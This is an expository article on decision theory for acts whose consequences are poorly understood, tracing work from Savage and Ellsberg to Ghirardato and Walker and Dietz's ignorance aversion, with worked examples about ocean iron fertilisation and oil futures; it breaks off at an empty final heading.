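# Deciding about acts whose consequences are poorly understood

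## What does it mean not to understand an act?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among options when it does not know everything that affects their outcomes. The American statistician Leonard Savage published its most influential version in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. The only thing Savage's agent does not know is which of several possible situations is the actual one. It knows exactly what each option would lead to in each situation.

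In many real choices, an agent can't tell what an act would do, even in situations they can describe in some detail. A government with a new scheme for cooling the climate may be in this position, as may a doctor with an untried drug. Economists and philosophers have built several models of choice under this kind of ignorance, but disagree about whether it gives an agent a reason for extra caution.

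### Savage's decision table

Savage's own example is about making an omelette. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey retold it in *Savage's Omelet*, a paper for the 1976 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association. Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth is unbroken beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
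|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

The columns are states, the possible ways the world could be. The handbook chapter *Decision Theory* defines a state as the features of the environment that help determine what follows from the options. Here the only such feature is the condition of the egg. The rows are acts, and each cell holds an outcome. Mathematically, an act f is a function that takes a state s and returns one outcome, f(s).

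To compare the rows, the agent gives each state a probability p(s) and each outcome a utility u, a number for how much it values that outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(f) = p(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + p(s₂) × u(f(s₂)) + … + p(sₙ) × u(f(sₙ))

The agent picks the act with the highest figure. Savage derived this formula from conditions on an agent's preferences among acts. He proved that anyone who meets them all chooses as if they assigned a single probability to each state and a utility to each outcome, then maximised the probability-weighted average utility. The condition that critics attack most is the sure-thing principle: if two acts give the same outcome in some state, the choice between them should not depend on what that outcome is.

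All of this assumes that the agent can fill in the table. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) explain in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* that this requires complete states, meaning states in which the agent knows exactly what any action would lead to. If the agent cannot write an option down as a row of definite outcomes, the option is not an act in Savage's sense, and the formula has no outcomes to average.

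Savage acknowledged that his theory was strictly valid only in what he called a small world. He explained the idea with two proverbs, which the paper *Making decisions in large worlds* discusses. In a small world the agent can always look before it leaps, whereas in a large world there are some bridges it cannot cross until it comes to them. Savage also conceded that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every relevant contingency.

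### Unknown probabilities

Much of the work on the limits of Savage's theory challenges a different assumption, that the agent has a definite probability for every state. The central example is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) gives the details. The urn holds 90 balls. 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the agent does not know. Someone will draw one ball. The agent chooses first between bets 1 and 2, then between bets 3 and 4.

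| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest possible chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 |
| 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People typically prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more probable than black and the second implies the reverse. These preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with the yellow payoff raised from $0 to $100. Uncertainty about which probabilities to assign is called ambiguity, and a preference for bets with known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion.

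Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, characterised a rule that fits these choices. The agent works with a whole set C of priors, the probability assignments it is unwilling to exclude. It calculates an act's expected utility under each of them and values the act by the lowest result:

V(f) = the minimum, over all priors P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

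For the urn, C contains every assignment that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black a probability from 0 to 2/3. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, the last column shows the values of the four bets, and the agent chooses bets 1 and 4. C can be narrower in other cases. For an untested coin, Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, suggest a chance of heads between 45 and 55 per cent, so a maxmin agent would value a bet on either side at 0.45.

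Such an agent can also benefit from hedging, which means mixing acts so that the good outcomes of one offset the bad outcomes of the other. Suppose it is indifferent between betting on black and betting on yellow. If it tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, it wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains, which is better than either bet alone under the maxmin rule.

The urn is ambiguous, but it is still a small world. Once the colour of the ball is known, anyone can tell what each bet pays. The agent lacks only the probabilities of the colours. A decision table can have other gaps. Svetlova and van Elst point out that its list of states may be incomplete, and the thesis *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* adds "option uncertainty", in which the agent cannot assign a unique outcome to every state. These gaps can remain even if the agent has a probability for every state it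 has listed.

### Coarse states, missing states and acts too complex to evaluate

An agent may describe the possible states of the world too coarsely to determine what an act leads to. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with someone who can spend money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti. The outcomes depend on whether it rains and whether Haiti has a revolution, but the person thinks only about rain. That is enough for two of the options, whose values don't depend on a revolution. The umbrella is worth 5 if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, and saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't. The investment returns −100 if there is a revolution and 10 if there isn't, so it has no single value in either the state "rain" or the state "no rain".

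Whether an agent understands an act depends on both the act and the list of states. Given the same two states, the agent understands the umbrella perfectly and the investment hardly at all. Adding revolution to the table would fix the problem, if the agent thinks of it. Sometimes no added state would help, because if the world is not deterministic, even a maximally detailed state may leave the result of an act to chance.

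When states are coarse, the agent also faces questions about what would happen if it did something, as well as questions about how things are, such as whether it will rain. For example, it may not know what the investment would return in the rain, and if it turns the investment down, it may never find out.

A revolution in Haiti falls somewhere inside the investor's columns, because it must happen either in rain or in dry weather. Other possibilities are missing states, which fall outside every column. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde give an example from roulette in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. A European wheel has pockets numbered 0 to 36, and an American wheel has one more, marked 00. A gambler who has only heard of the European game sits down at an American table. The ball could land on 00, but this gambler has never thought of that outcome. By contrast, a gambler who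 knows both wheels and wrongly believes that this one is European has considered 00 and dismissed it.

Neither gambler prepares for 00, but Dekel and colleagues argue that an unlisted possibility differs from one with probability zero. On their account, a statement with no information in it, such as "event x might or might not happen", can change the decision of someone who had not thought of x, but not of someone who had already considered x and ruled it out. They also give a practical reason. Short-term contracts are attractive partly because the parties can foresee the near future better than the distant future. If the parties gave unforeseen events probability zero, they would see no disadvantage in leaving those events out of a long contract, and the short contract would lose this advantage.

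Ordinary probability handles new possibilities badly, because probabilities must add up to one and any probability given to a new possibility must be taken from the old ones. The economist George Shackle objected to this in 1949. Machina and Siniscalchi recount his example of four equally qualified candidates for a post. Each has a probability of 1/4, but nobody would be surprised to see any of them appointed. With eight such candidates, each probability falls to 1/8, and still nobody would be surprised. Shackle therefore proposed measuring belief by potential surprise, which stays at zero for the old candidates however many good new ones apply. An agent that prefers to keep probabilities can add a column headed "none of the above", which completes the list of states but is about as coarse as a state can be.

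Gaps in the list of states do not always matter. In another example from Dekel and colleagues, a commuter choosing a route to work leaves out construction sites, ambulances and many other factors. As long as the commuter has a good estimate of how long each route takes, it makes no difference which of these factors they foresaw.

In the last case, the agent has a complete and unambiguous description of the act but has not calculated what follows from it. An example is a bet that pays $100 if the millionth digit of π is even. Machina and Siniscalchi mention that digit as an example of uncertainty about a deterministic fact, which they distinguish from uncertainty about a coin or a horse race. Refining the states of the world or adding more of them would not help, because the digit is the same in every possible state. Many savers are in much the same position with a pension plan that has forty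 pages of published formulas. They can read every rule and still be unable to say what the plan will pay them.

In all of these cases, the agent understands the act poorly. Either they cannot determine its outcome even when told which of the listed states is actual, or they cannot evaluate it even though the description is complete. This differs from uncertainty about values, where the agent is unsure how good an outcome is. Such uncertainty can make it hard to choose even between acts the agent understands completely. For example, a family may know everything about two houses and still not know whether a garden is worth a longer journey to work.

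Researchers disagree about whether caution towards poorly understood acts is just a form of ambiguity aversion. There is a clear difference in what the agent is missing, though, and it affects what the agent can do next. If a state is too coarse, the agent can investigate what separates the cases inside it. If a state is missing, the agent has to search for possibilities without knowing what they are. If an act is too complex, the agent needs time, computing power or a simpler description.

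### A wind farm and an ocean

Suppose a policy-maker can fund one of two ways to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. One is to build a wind farm that replaces a fossil-fuel power plant. The other is to pour iron into the ocean, which stimulates blooms of phytoplankton that take up carbon dioxide. The contrast comes from *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2018), but the payoffs below are invented, and their unit does not matter. The policy-maker distinguishes two equally likely states. In s₁, global temperature is sensitive to greenhouse gases, so reducing them is worth more; in s₂, it is less sensitive.

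| | s₁ (probability 1/2) | s₂ (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 40 | 20 |
| Ocean iron | 100 or 20 | 60 or −20 |

The wind farm is an act in Savage's sense, with one payoff in each state and an expected value of ½ × 40 + ½ × 20 = 30. The ocean scheme is not, because even if the policy-maker learned that s₁ was the actual state, it would not know whether the iron would yield 100 or 20.

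An agent could treat the two possibilities within each state as equally likely. The ocean scheme is then worth an average of 60 in s₁ and 20 in s₂, so its expected value is ½ × 60 + ½ × 20 = 40. If utility is linear, meaning proportional to the payoff, an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the ocean scheme, because 40 is more than the alternative's 30.

That calculation gets its definite answer by splitting each state in two. It replaces s₁ with "s₁, and the iron works well" and "s₁, and the iron works badly", each with probability 1/4, and splits s₂ in the same way. With four columns, every cell holds a single number and Savage's formula applies again. But the new states are distinguished only by the results they were meant to explain. The policy-maker cannot say what in the ocean would make the iron work well or badly, so it has little basis for treating the two as equally likely.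 It could instead keep the original two columns and enter a single vague outcome, "whatever the iron does in s₁". That would also complete the table, but the policy-maker would not know what utility to give that outcome. Either way, it still lacks knowledge it needs, now about the probabilities or the utilities instead of the outcomes.

None of this makes 40 wrong. The commuter's estimate of travel time also averages over causes that the commuter has never listed, and it is a good basis for choosing a route. But the commuter has driven to work before, and the policy-maker has no comparable record for the iron. An expected-utility agent that accepts the even odds still chooses the ocean scheme, which raises the question of whether it should.

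## How can an act be valued when one state allows several outcomes?

If the policy-maker doesn't know whether the iron would yield 100 or 20 in s₁, it can write both numbers in the cell. The ocean scheme then gives the set {100, 20} in s₁ and {60, −20} in s₂, while the wind farm gives {40} and {20}. The table now holds only what the policy-maker knows, but to compare the rows, the policy-maker must decide how to value a set of outcomes.

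One way to value such an act is to assume a default for whatever the agent has not considered. Modica, Rustichini and Tallon, whose proposal Dekel and colleagues describe, suggest that an agent who thinks only about rain implicitly assumes that Haiti will have no revolution, and so values the investment at 10. In some settings, however, this agent behaves exactly as if it had considered a revolution and given it probability zero, so an agent that suspects it is missing something needs a different method.

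### From a set of outcomes to a single value

*Coping with ignorance* (Ghirardato, 2001) models an agent that knows its picture of the decision problem is too coarse. The agent treats each act as a function from coarse states to sets of possible outcomes. For example, the investment in Haiti maps both rain and dry weather to {−100, 10}.

Ghirardato then applies Savage's conditions to preferences among these acts. He keeps the sure-thing principle, with sets of outcomes in place of single outcomes. Under these conditions, the agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, with a probability for each coarse state and a utility U for each set of outcomes.

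So far, nothing connects the utility of a set to the utilities of the outcomes in it, and an agent could value {100, 20} at less than 20. Ghirardato rules this out with one more axiom. The agent must like the best outcome in a set at least as much as the set, and the set at least as much as its worst outcome. The utility of a set Y then lies somewhere between the two:

U(Y) = a(Y) × (utility of the worst outcome in Y) + (1 − a(Y)) × (utility of the best outcome in Y)

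The number a(Y) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from one set Y to another. Ghirardato interprets it as a measure of pessimism.

Suppose the policy-maker uses the same a for every set. In the worst case, the ocean scheme is worth ½ × 20 + ½ × (−20) = 0. In the best case, it is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 60 = 80. Its value is therefore a × 0 + (1 − a) × 80, which the policy-maker compares with the wind farm's 30.

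| Weight a on the worst case | Value of the ocean scheme | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Ocean iron |
| 0.5 | 40 | Ocean iron |
| 0.625 | 30 | Either |
| 0.75 | 20 | Wind farm |
| 1 | 0 | Wind farm |

With a = 0.5, the scheme is worth 40, the same as when the policy-maker treated good and bad results as equally likely, because with only two outcomes, a weight of 0.5 on the worse one has the same effect as a probability of 0.5. An observer could not tell from this choice alone whether someone is a pessimist or thinks the iron will probably fail. A third outcome can distinguish them. If the iron might also yield 90 in s₁, an agent that thinks all three results equally likely raises its value for s₁ from 60 to 70, while an agent that keeps a at 0.5 stays at 60 because it considers only the best and worst outcomes, 100 and 20.

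### Why the weights don't add up

An agent with a = 1 for every set averages over the coarse states in the usual way, but counts only the worst outcome in each. Its beliefs about payoffs then differ from ordinary probabilities. For the ocean scheme, the policy-maker puts a weight of ½ on the set {100, 20} and ½ on {60, −20}, without dividing either weight among the outcomes in the set. The policy-maker's belief in an event is the total weight on sets that lie wholly inside that event.

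| Event | Sets wholly inside it | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of at least −20 | Both | 1 |
| Payoff of at least 20 | {100, 20} | ½ |
| Payoff of at least 60 | Neither | 0 |
| Payoff below 60 | Neither | 0 |

The payoff must be either at least 60 or below 60, yet the two beliefs add up to 0 instead of 1. A measure built from weights on sets in this way is a belief function, an idea from the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. It is non-additive, meaning the belief in an event can exceed the sum of the beliefs in its parts.

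The agent can calculate an act's value directly from these beliefs. It starts with the payoff it is sure of, −20, and adds each increase to a higher possible payoff, multiplied by its belief that it will get at least that payoff. The increase from −20 to 20 adds 40 × ½ = 20, and the increases to 60 and 100 add nothing. The total is 0, the same as the expected worst outcome. Economists call this method Choquet expected utility.

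A belief of 0 in a payoff of at least 60 doesn't mean the policy-maker has ruled it out. Both sets contain such a payoff, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) shows how a similar range arises when one person's words are too coarse to express another's. In its example, one person describes oil prices in steps of $10 and the other in steps of 100 yuan, taken to equal $15. If the second person says the price is between 500 and 700 yuan, the exact range is $75 to $105. The first person can only bracket this range between the narrower "$80 to $100" and the wider "$70 to $110". The probabilities of these two ranges are lower and upper limits on the probability of the original statement.

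Non-additive beliefs usually come from theories that give up the sure-thing principle, and Dekel and colleagues remark that it may seem surprising to get them from a theory that keeps it. Ellsberg's urn helps explain this. Suppose the agent sees only two states, "red", with probability 1/3, and "not red", with probability 2/3. A bet on black then gives {$100, $0} in "not red". If the agent values each act by its worst outcome in each state, the four bets have the same values as under the maxmin rule, so the agent again chooses bets 1 and 4.

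This agent obeys the sure-thing principle for its own two states, "red" and "not red". Raising the payoff on yellow reverses its preference because yellow is not one of those states. In "not red", the change turns bet 1's possible outcomes from {$0} into {$0, $100}, and bet 2's from {$100, $0} into {$100}. The sure-thing principle covers changes that affect both acts in the same way, but this change guarantees a win in "not red" only for bet 2.

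### Not knowing what an event implies

Mukerji (1996), in *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model*, derives similar mathematics from how an agent reasons. The agent can assign probabilities to the events it has in mind, but knows it doesn't fully grasp what those events imply.

Suppose an investor gives a rise in interest rates a probability of 0.6. She is sure that a rate rise would push down a bank's share price, but has no idea what the price would do otherwise. Her belief that the price will fall is 0.6, the probability of the only event that implies a fall. Her belief that it will not fall is 0, because neither event implies that. The remaining 0.4 is the probability of no rate rise, which is compatible with either result.

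Mukerji treats caution as an additional assumption, separate from the non-additive beliefs that describe what the agent can't work out. If the investor is also cautious and has linear utility, she assigns a value of $60 to a bet that pays $100 on a fall, and zero to the opposite bet. Someone with the same incomplete understanding but a more hopeful attitude could value both bets more highly.

The investor at least knows she is missing something. In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020) analyse agents that misperceive the decision problem because they overlook logical connections between events. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin argue that many of the mistakes people make in experiments arise this way. An agent that doesn't suspect it has overlooked a connection has no reason to be cautious about it.

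As the agent learns more, its weights move from larger sets to smaller ones. If the investor discovers that the shares will hold their value unless rates rise, her belief in "no fall" goes from 0 to 0.4, and her beliefs then add up to 1. In a working paper that preceded the published article, Ghirardato (1995) argues that an agent whose perception becomes increasingly fine ends up resembling Savage's agent. He also has to assume that its perception matches reality. An investor who wrongly convinces herself that the shares will hold their value also has beliefs that add up to 1, so having such beliefs doesn't prove that she understands the investment.

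### Finding coarse states in an agent's choices

Ghirardato's theory takes the sets of outcomes as given, although they are supposed to describe how the agent sees its options. Dekel and colleagues regard this as the main gap in the theory, and Ghirardato acknowledges it. An observer can see that the policy-maker rejected the ocean scheme, but not that the policy-maker had {60, −20} in mind for s₂. Unless the observer can recover the sets from choices, it is unclear whether any behaviour could refute the theory.

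Minardi and Savochkin (2016), in *Subjective Contingencies and Limited Bayesian Updating*, look for coarse states in how people respond to news. In their example, a firm will pay a dividend at the end of the year and then close. The dividend is $4 if demand is strong and the firm expands to meet it, $2 if demand is strong and the firm does nothing, and $1 if demand is weak. Low mid-year profits can mean either that demand is weak or that the firm is spending money on expansion.

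An investor is willing to pay for an option that is worth something only if the dividend is $4. But after a report of low mid-year profits, she will pay no more than $1 for a share. No single set of probabilities for the three scenarios explains both choices. She wouldn't pay for the option if she thought expansion was impossible, and she would pay more than $1 for the share if she thought it was possible, because low profits are compatible with expansion. She seems not to have connected low profits with the possibility of expansion.

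In one version of this model, the agent averages over the detailed possibilities inside each coarse state. Before any news arrives, this agent is indistinguishable from an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. A coarse view of the world makes an agent cautious only if the agent also treats the possibilities inside a coarse state pessimistically. Minardi and Savochkin suggest it might do so because it knows its understanding is coarse.

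The economist David Kreps had earlier proposed detecting that awareness by looking at how much people want to keep their options open. If the policy-maker would choose the wind farm if it had to commit today, but would rather keep both projects available and decide later, it must believe it could learn something that would make it prefer the iron. If it thought its list of states was complete, it could write a contract now specifying an act for each state.

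Kreps derived a list of subjective states from an agent's preferences among menus of options, with one state for each way the agent might later rank the options. The agent values a menu by adding up the utility of its best option in each state. Dekel and colleagues show that more than one list can fit the same preferences. Someone who only cares how many of three dishes a menu offers could have in mind three possible moods, each with an appetite for a single dish, or three complete rankings of the dishes. An observer therefore can't count the states to measure how much the agent suspects it has overlooked.

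A wish for flexibility when choosing among menus fits an agent that knows its states are coarse, but it also fits one whose states are complete. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007) note in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity* that Kreps suggested an agent that foresees every relevant circumstance, but doesn't know which will occur, would make the same choices as one that doesn't foresee them and only acts as if it did.

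### Why coarseness makes hedging attractive

Epstein and colleagues look for behaviour that the standard version of Kreps's model rules out. They argue that an agent that is aware its states are coarse, and dislikes this, will want to hedge.

A second ocean scheme might succeed exactly when the iron fails. In s₁, it yields 20 when the iron yields 100, and 100 when the iron yields 20. In s₂, it yields −20 when the iron yields 60, and 60 when the iron yields −20. By the worst-case rule, each scheme is worth 0. If the policy-maker splits its budget equally between them, and payoffs are proportional to spending, it gets 60 in s₁ and 20 in s₂, whichever scheme succeeds. The split is therefore worth ½ × 60 + ½ × 20 = 40.

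Tossing a coin to choose between the schemes can have the same effect, but only if the toss comes late enough. The timing makes no difference to a standard expected-utility agent, but Epstein and colleagues compare their agent to someone playing against a malevolent opponent, who fills in the missing details after the agent has chosen. If the coin lands first, the opponent knows which scheme to sabotage, and the policy-maker is back to a value of 0. If it lands after the details are settled, any details that ruin one scheme make the other succeed.

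What the agent expects to learn also matters. If it expects to know all the details before its final choice, it can pick the better scheme then, and a coin toss at that stage is useless. Epstein and colleagues represent this agent with a set of probability assignments and a maxmin rule like Gilboa and Schmeidler's. If the agent expects to learn only which coarse state is actual, it will still want to hedge at the later stage. In that case, it values a menu by finding the option with the best worst case in each coarse state and averaging these worst-case values over the coarse states. When the menu holds a single act, this is Ghirardato's formula with a = 1.

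Not every mixture of acts has this advantage. In the worst case, a half-share in the wind farm and a half-share in the iron are together worth 30 in s₁ and 0 in s₂, or 15 on average. That is halfway between the values of the two projects, so the policy-maker gains nothing from combining them. To see an advantage in combining the two ocean schemes, the policy-maker must suspect that their failures offset each other. Epstein and colleagues say that a vague suspicion is enough. That is plausible for two schemes that rely on opposite conditions, but less so when the agent has no idea why either might fail.

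An agent that dislikes unknown probabilities also hedges, as Ellsberg's urn shows. Epstein and colleagues accept that the two kinds of hedging are similar and treat coarseness as one source of ambiguity.

### Judging a description by its worst instance

People often choose between descriptions rather than between acts with known outcomes. A firm agrees to the wording of a contract, and a parliament votes on the text of a bill. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, ask when someone who makes such choices is following a worst-case rule. They start only with the descriptions and the agent's ranking of them, and impose two axioms:

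1. The agent likes a more specific description at least as much as a more general one that covers it.
2. If the agent strictly prefers description A to description C, and description B to C, it also strictly prefers "A or B" to C.

They prove that an agent satisfies both axioms exactly when it behaves as if it ranked fully detailed outcomes and judged each description by the worst outcome that fits it. Such an agent prefers "apple" to "banana" if some banana is worse than every apple. The observer doesn't need to know the detailed outcomes in advance, because the proof constructs them from the descriptions.

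The first axiom is a stronger assumption than it looks. Because "bruised apple" is more specific than "apple", the agent must like the offer of a bruised apple at least as much as the offer of an apple. Most people would rather have the unspecified apple, since most apples in shops are fine. The axiom makes sense from a worst-case point of view, because an unspecified apple might turn out to be bruised, or worse.

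Piermont and Pivato motivate the rule with cases in which someone else will exploit the vagueness, such as the other party to a contract. They also describe the reverse case, in which the agent or an ally will choose the outcome. The agent then judges a description by its best instance and prefers more general descriptions, much as Kreps's agent prefers larger menus. The iron example fits neither case, because neither an opponent nor the policy-maker will decide how the phytoplankton respond.

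An agent that judges by the worst case ignores beliefs about which outcome in a set is more likely, so its decision depends heavily on which outcomes it counts as possible. Suppose that, after trials, the policy-maker believes the iron almost always works but cannot rule out failure. The scheme's value stays at 0, because 20 and −20 are still the worst outcomes in their sets. If someone then points out a remote chance of −1,000 in s₂, the value drops to ½ × 20 + ½ × (−1,000) = −490.

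A fixed weight a below 1 makes the valuation less pessimistic, but the agent still ignores how likely each outcome is. In Ghirardato's more general formula, a can vary from set to set, but it still depends only on the outcomes in the set. If two states both allow {100, 20}, the agent must value the set equally in each, even if it thinks 100 is much more likely in one of them.

*How to deal with partially analyzable acts?* (Jaffray and Jeleva, 2009) proposes a compromise for acts that the agent has analysed only in part. The agent uses expected utility where it knows the outcomes and their probabilities, and considers only the best and worst outcomes for the rest. A policy-maker with good data on iron in some waters and none in others could use those data without pretending to have more. But it would have to ignore any reason it had to think failure unlikely in the untested waters.

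## What is ignorance aversion?

Walker and Dietz propose a theory in which an agent can judge some results of a poorly understood act more likely than others and still be cautious because it does not understand the act. None of the rules so far allows both. The agent assigns probabilities even to results it can't explain, but may treat that uncertainty more cautiously than an ordinary risk. Walker and Dietz call this extra caution ignorance aversion. Their theory has circulated as a working paper since 2011, and the formal definition of ignorance aversion changed between the first version and the latest, dated December 2018.

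### Understanding and conscious unawareness

For Walker and Dietz, an agent understands an act if it is certain of the act's consequence in each state on its list of states, however coarse that list is. An agent is consciously unaware if it doesn't think it understands every available act. It suspects that its list leaves something out, but it can't say what. As Walker and Dietz pointed out in 2011, an agent that could name the missing features would no longer be unaware of them.

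An observer could detect conscious unawareness by offering a policy-maker two tickets. One pays $100 if the ocean iron yields at least 60 in s₁, and the other pays $100 if it yields less than 60 in s₁. A policy-maker who understood the scheme would know which ticket was worthless. One who would pay something for each must think both results are possible in s₁.

Understanding in this sense depends on what the agent believes, so someone who is certain what an act will do in every state understands it, even if they are wrong.

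### The oil trader's four bets

The main example in the paper is a trader who can spend $1 million on six-month oil futures at $100 a barrel. The result depends on the price of oil in six months, and she can think of only one thing that might affect that price, a war in the Middle East. She thinks the price could be anything from $70 to $115 if peace holds, and anything from $85 to $130 if war breaks out.

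She can also bet on a horse, Mighty Monty, who has had tendinitis. She is sure that he will win if he has fully recovered and lose if he hasn't. Her list therefore has four states, which combine peace or war with a horse that has or hasn't recovered. In each state she knows whether he wins but not the price of oil, so she understands bets on the horse but not the futures.

Someone now offers her $100 bets. The oil bet pays if the futures return more than $1.1 million, which means a price above $110. The horse bet pays if Mighty Monty wins. Each bet also has a reverse that pays exactly when the original doesn't.

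| | Horse wins, oil above $110 | Horse wins, oil at $110 or less | Horse loses, oil above $110 | Horse loses, oil at $110 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil bet | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Horse bet | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Reverse oil bet | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Reverse horse bet | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Suppose she prefers the horse bet to the oil bet. The two pay the same in the first and last columns, so by the sure-thing principle her preference should depend only on the middle two. In those middle columns, the reverse oil bet pays the same as the horse bet, and the reverse horse bet pays the same as the oil bet. The two reverse bets also pay the same as each other in the first and last columns, so she should prefer the reverse oil bet to the reverse horse bet.

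Walker and Dietz want to allow the trader to prefer the horse bet both times. As with Ellsberg's urn, no single assignment of probabilities fits both choices. But she can explain them, because she prefers acts she understands, and she understands both horse bets but neither oil bet.

The argument from the sure-thing principle does not account for this. Suppose the horse has recovered, so that only the first two columns matter. The horse bet then pays $100 for sure, and the oil bet is a gamble on the price. If the payoff in the first column falls from $100 to $0 for both bets, the horse bet becomes a gamble on the price and the oil bet pays $0 for sure. Although the change is the same for both, she now understands the oil bet instead of the horse bet.

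### One attitude to risk, another to ignorance

Walker and Dietz model such an agent by listing, for each state, every combination of payoffs that the available acts might produce. In s₁, the policy-maker takes two combinations seriously. The wind farm yields 40 in both, while the iron yields 100 in one and 20 in the other. The agent then assigns a probability to each combination.

So far, this is the same as splitting s₁ into "the iron works well" and "the iron works badly". An expected-utility agent would go on to treat all the resulting columns alike. Walker and Dietz's agent uses one utility function for uncertainty about which state is actual and can use a different one for uncertainty about what the acts will pay within a state. It values an act a by the formula

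V(a) = Σₛ π(s) × u( ∫ φ(w(a)) dμₛ ), where u = v ∘ φ⁻¹

Here w is a combination of payoffs, one for each act, and w(a) is the payoff of act a. The integral is the average of φ(w(a)) in state s, weighted by the probabilities μₛ. The function u first reverses φ, which turns that average into a sure payoff the agent would accept in place of the act in that state. It then applies v, the agent's utility function for ordinary risks. The agent averages the results over the states, using the probabilities π.

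| Symbol | What it captures | Choices that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| π | How likely each listed state is | Bets on the states |
| v | Attitude to risks the agent understands | Choices among lotteries with known odds |
| μₛ | How likely each combination of payoffs is in state s | Bets on what the acts will pay if s is actual |
| φ | Attitude to uncertainty that the states don't resolve | The same bets, with different sums at stake |

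The formula has the same form as the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005 for agents unsure which probabilities to assign to their states.

Walker and Dietz prove that an agent follows their formula exactly when its preferences meet five conditions. It must maximise expected utility both when betting on payoffs within a single state and when choosing among acts that give a known lottery in each state. Its attitude to unexplained payoffs must be the same in every state. Its choice between two bets that differ in only one state must not depend on their payoffs in the other states, and its preferences over acts and bets must agree wherever the two are equivalent. The agent must also have an exhaustive list of states and know the range of possible payoffs. Walker and Dietz don't think the exhaustive list is a demanding requirement, since an agent can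 always add "none of the above".

Most of this is close to Savage's theory. The sure-thing principle still holds within each state, and when two acts have the same payoffs throughout a state. It can fail only when two acts share payoffs in only part of a state, as they do for the trader.

### Choosing between the wind farm and the iron

Suppose the policy-maker thinks the good and bad results of the iron are equally likely in each state. Let v be linear, to keep ordinary risk aversion out of the example. Let φ(x) = −exp(−x/50). φ rises with the payoff x but flattens out, so a loss lowers it by more than an equal gain raises it.

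In s₁, φ(100) is about −0.135 and φ(20) is about −0.670. Their average, −0.403, equals φ(45.5). The policy-maker therefore treats the iron in s₁ as worth a sure payoff of 45.5, although its average payoff there is 60. The same calculation gives 5.5 in s₂.

| | s₁ | s₂ | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Ocean iron, average payoff | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Ocean iron, with φ(x) = −exp(−x/50) | 45.5 | 5.5 | 25.5 |
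| Ocean iron, with φ(x) = −exp(−x/100) | 52.2 | 12.2 | 32.2 |

With 50 in the formula for φ, the policy-maker chooses the wind farm. With 100, φ is closer to a straight line, and the policy-maker chooses the iron. The two options tie when the number is about 77. The wind farm's value does not depend on this number, because its payoff in each state is certain and reversing φ returns that payoff.

The same φ produces the trader's choices. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the horse has recovered and, whether there is peace or war, a 50% chance that the price is above $110. Both horse bets are worth $50 to her. Each oil bet gives an even chance of $100 or $0 in every state, which is worth about $28 to her when φ's parameter is 50, so she chooses the horse both times.

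### More cautious than about an ordinary risk

A policy-maker can choose the wind farm without being ignorance averse. Suppose the policy-maker's utility for ordinary risks is also v(x) = −exp(−x/50). Then v and φ are the same function, u drops out of the formula, and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility over the four columns. This policy-maker values the wind farm at a sure payoff of about 29 and the iron at about 21.6. It too chooses the wind farm, but only because it dislikes risk of any kind.

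In the latest version of the theory, an agent is ignorance-averse if it is more averse to uncertainty it doesn't understand than to risk. To test for this, Walker and Dietz compare two options with the same probabilities for the same payoffs. For example, a policy-maker might choose between a fair coin toss for 100 or 20 and a project that yields either amount with equal probability in every state, for reasons the policy-maker can't explain. An ignorance-averse agent never prefers the project to the toss. If v is linear and the parameter in φ is 50, the agent values the toss at 60 and the project at 45.5.

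Walker and Dietz show that an agent passes this test for all such pairs exactly when u is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. This is the same as φ being more concave than v, meaning that it bends downwards more sharply. If v is linear, as in the policy-maker's table, φ only needs to be concave, but in general that is not enough. The introduction to the 2018 version mentions only the concavity of φ. That condition fits the 2011 version, where the test was whether the agent preferred a sure payment to a poorly understood act with the same average payoff. An ordinary risk-averse agent passes that test too.

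If one policy-maker rejects the iron and another accepts it, they may differ in how likely they think failure is, or in how they feel about risk, rather than in ignorance aversion. Walker and Dietz call one agent more ignorance averse than another only when both assign the same probabilities and have the same attitude to ordinary risk.

### Two cuts in emissions

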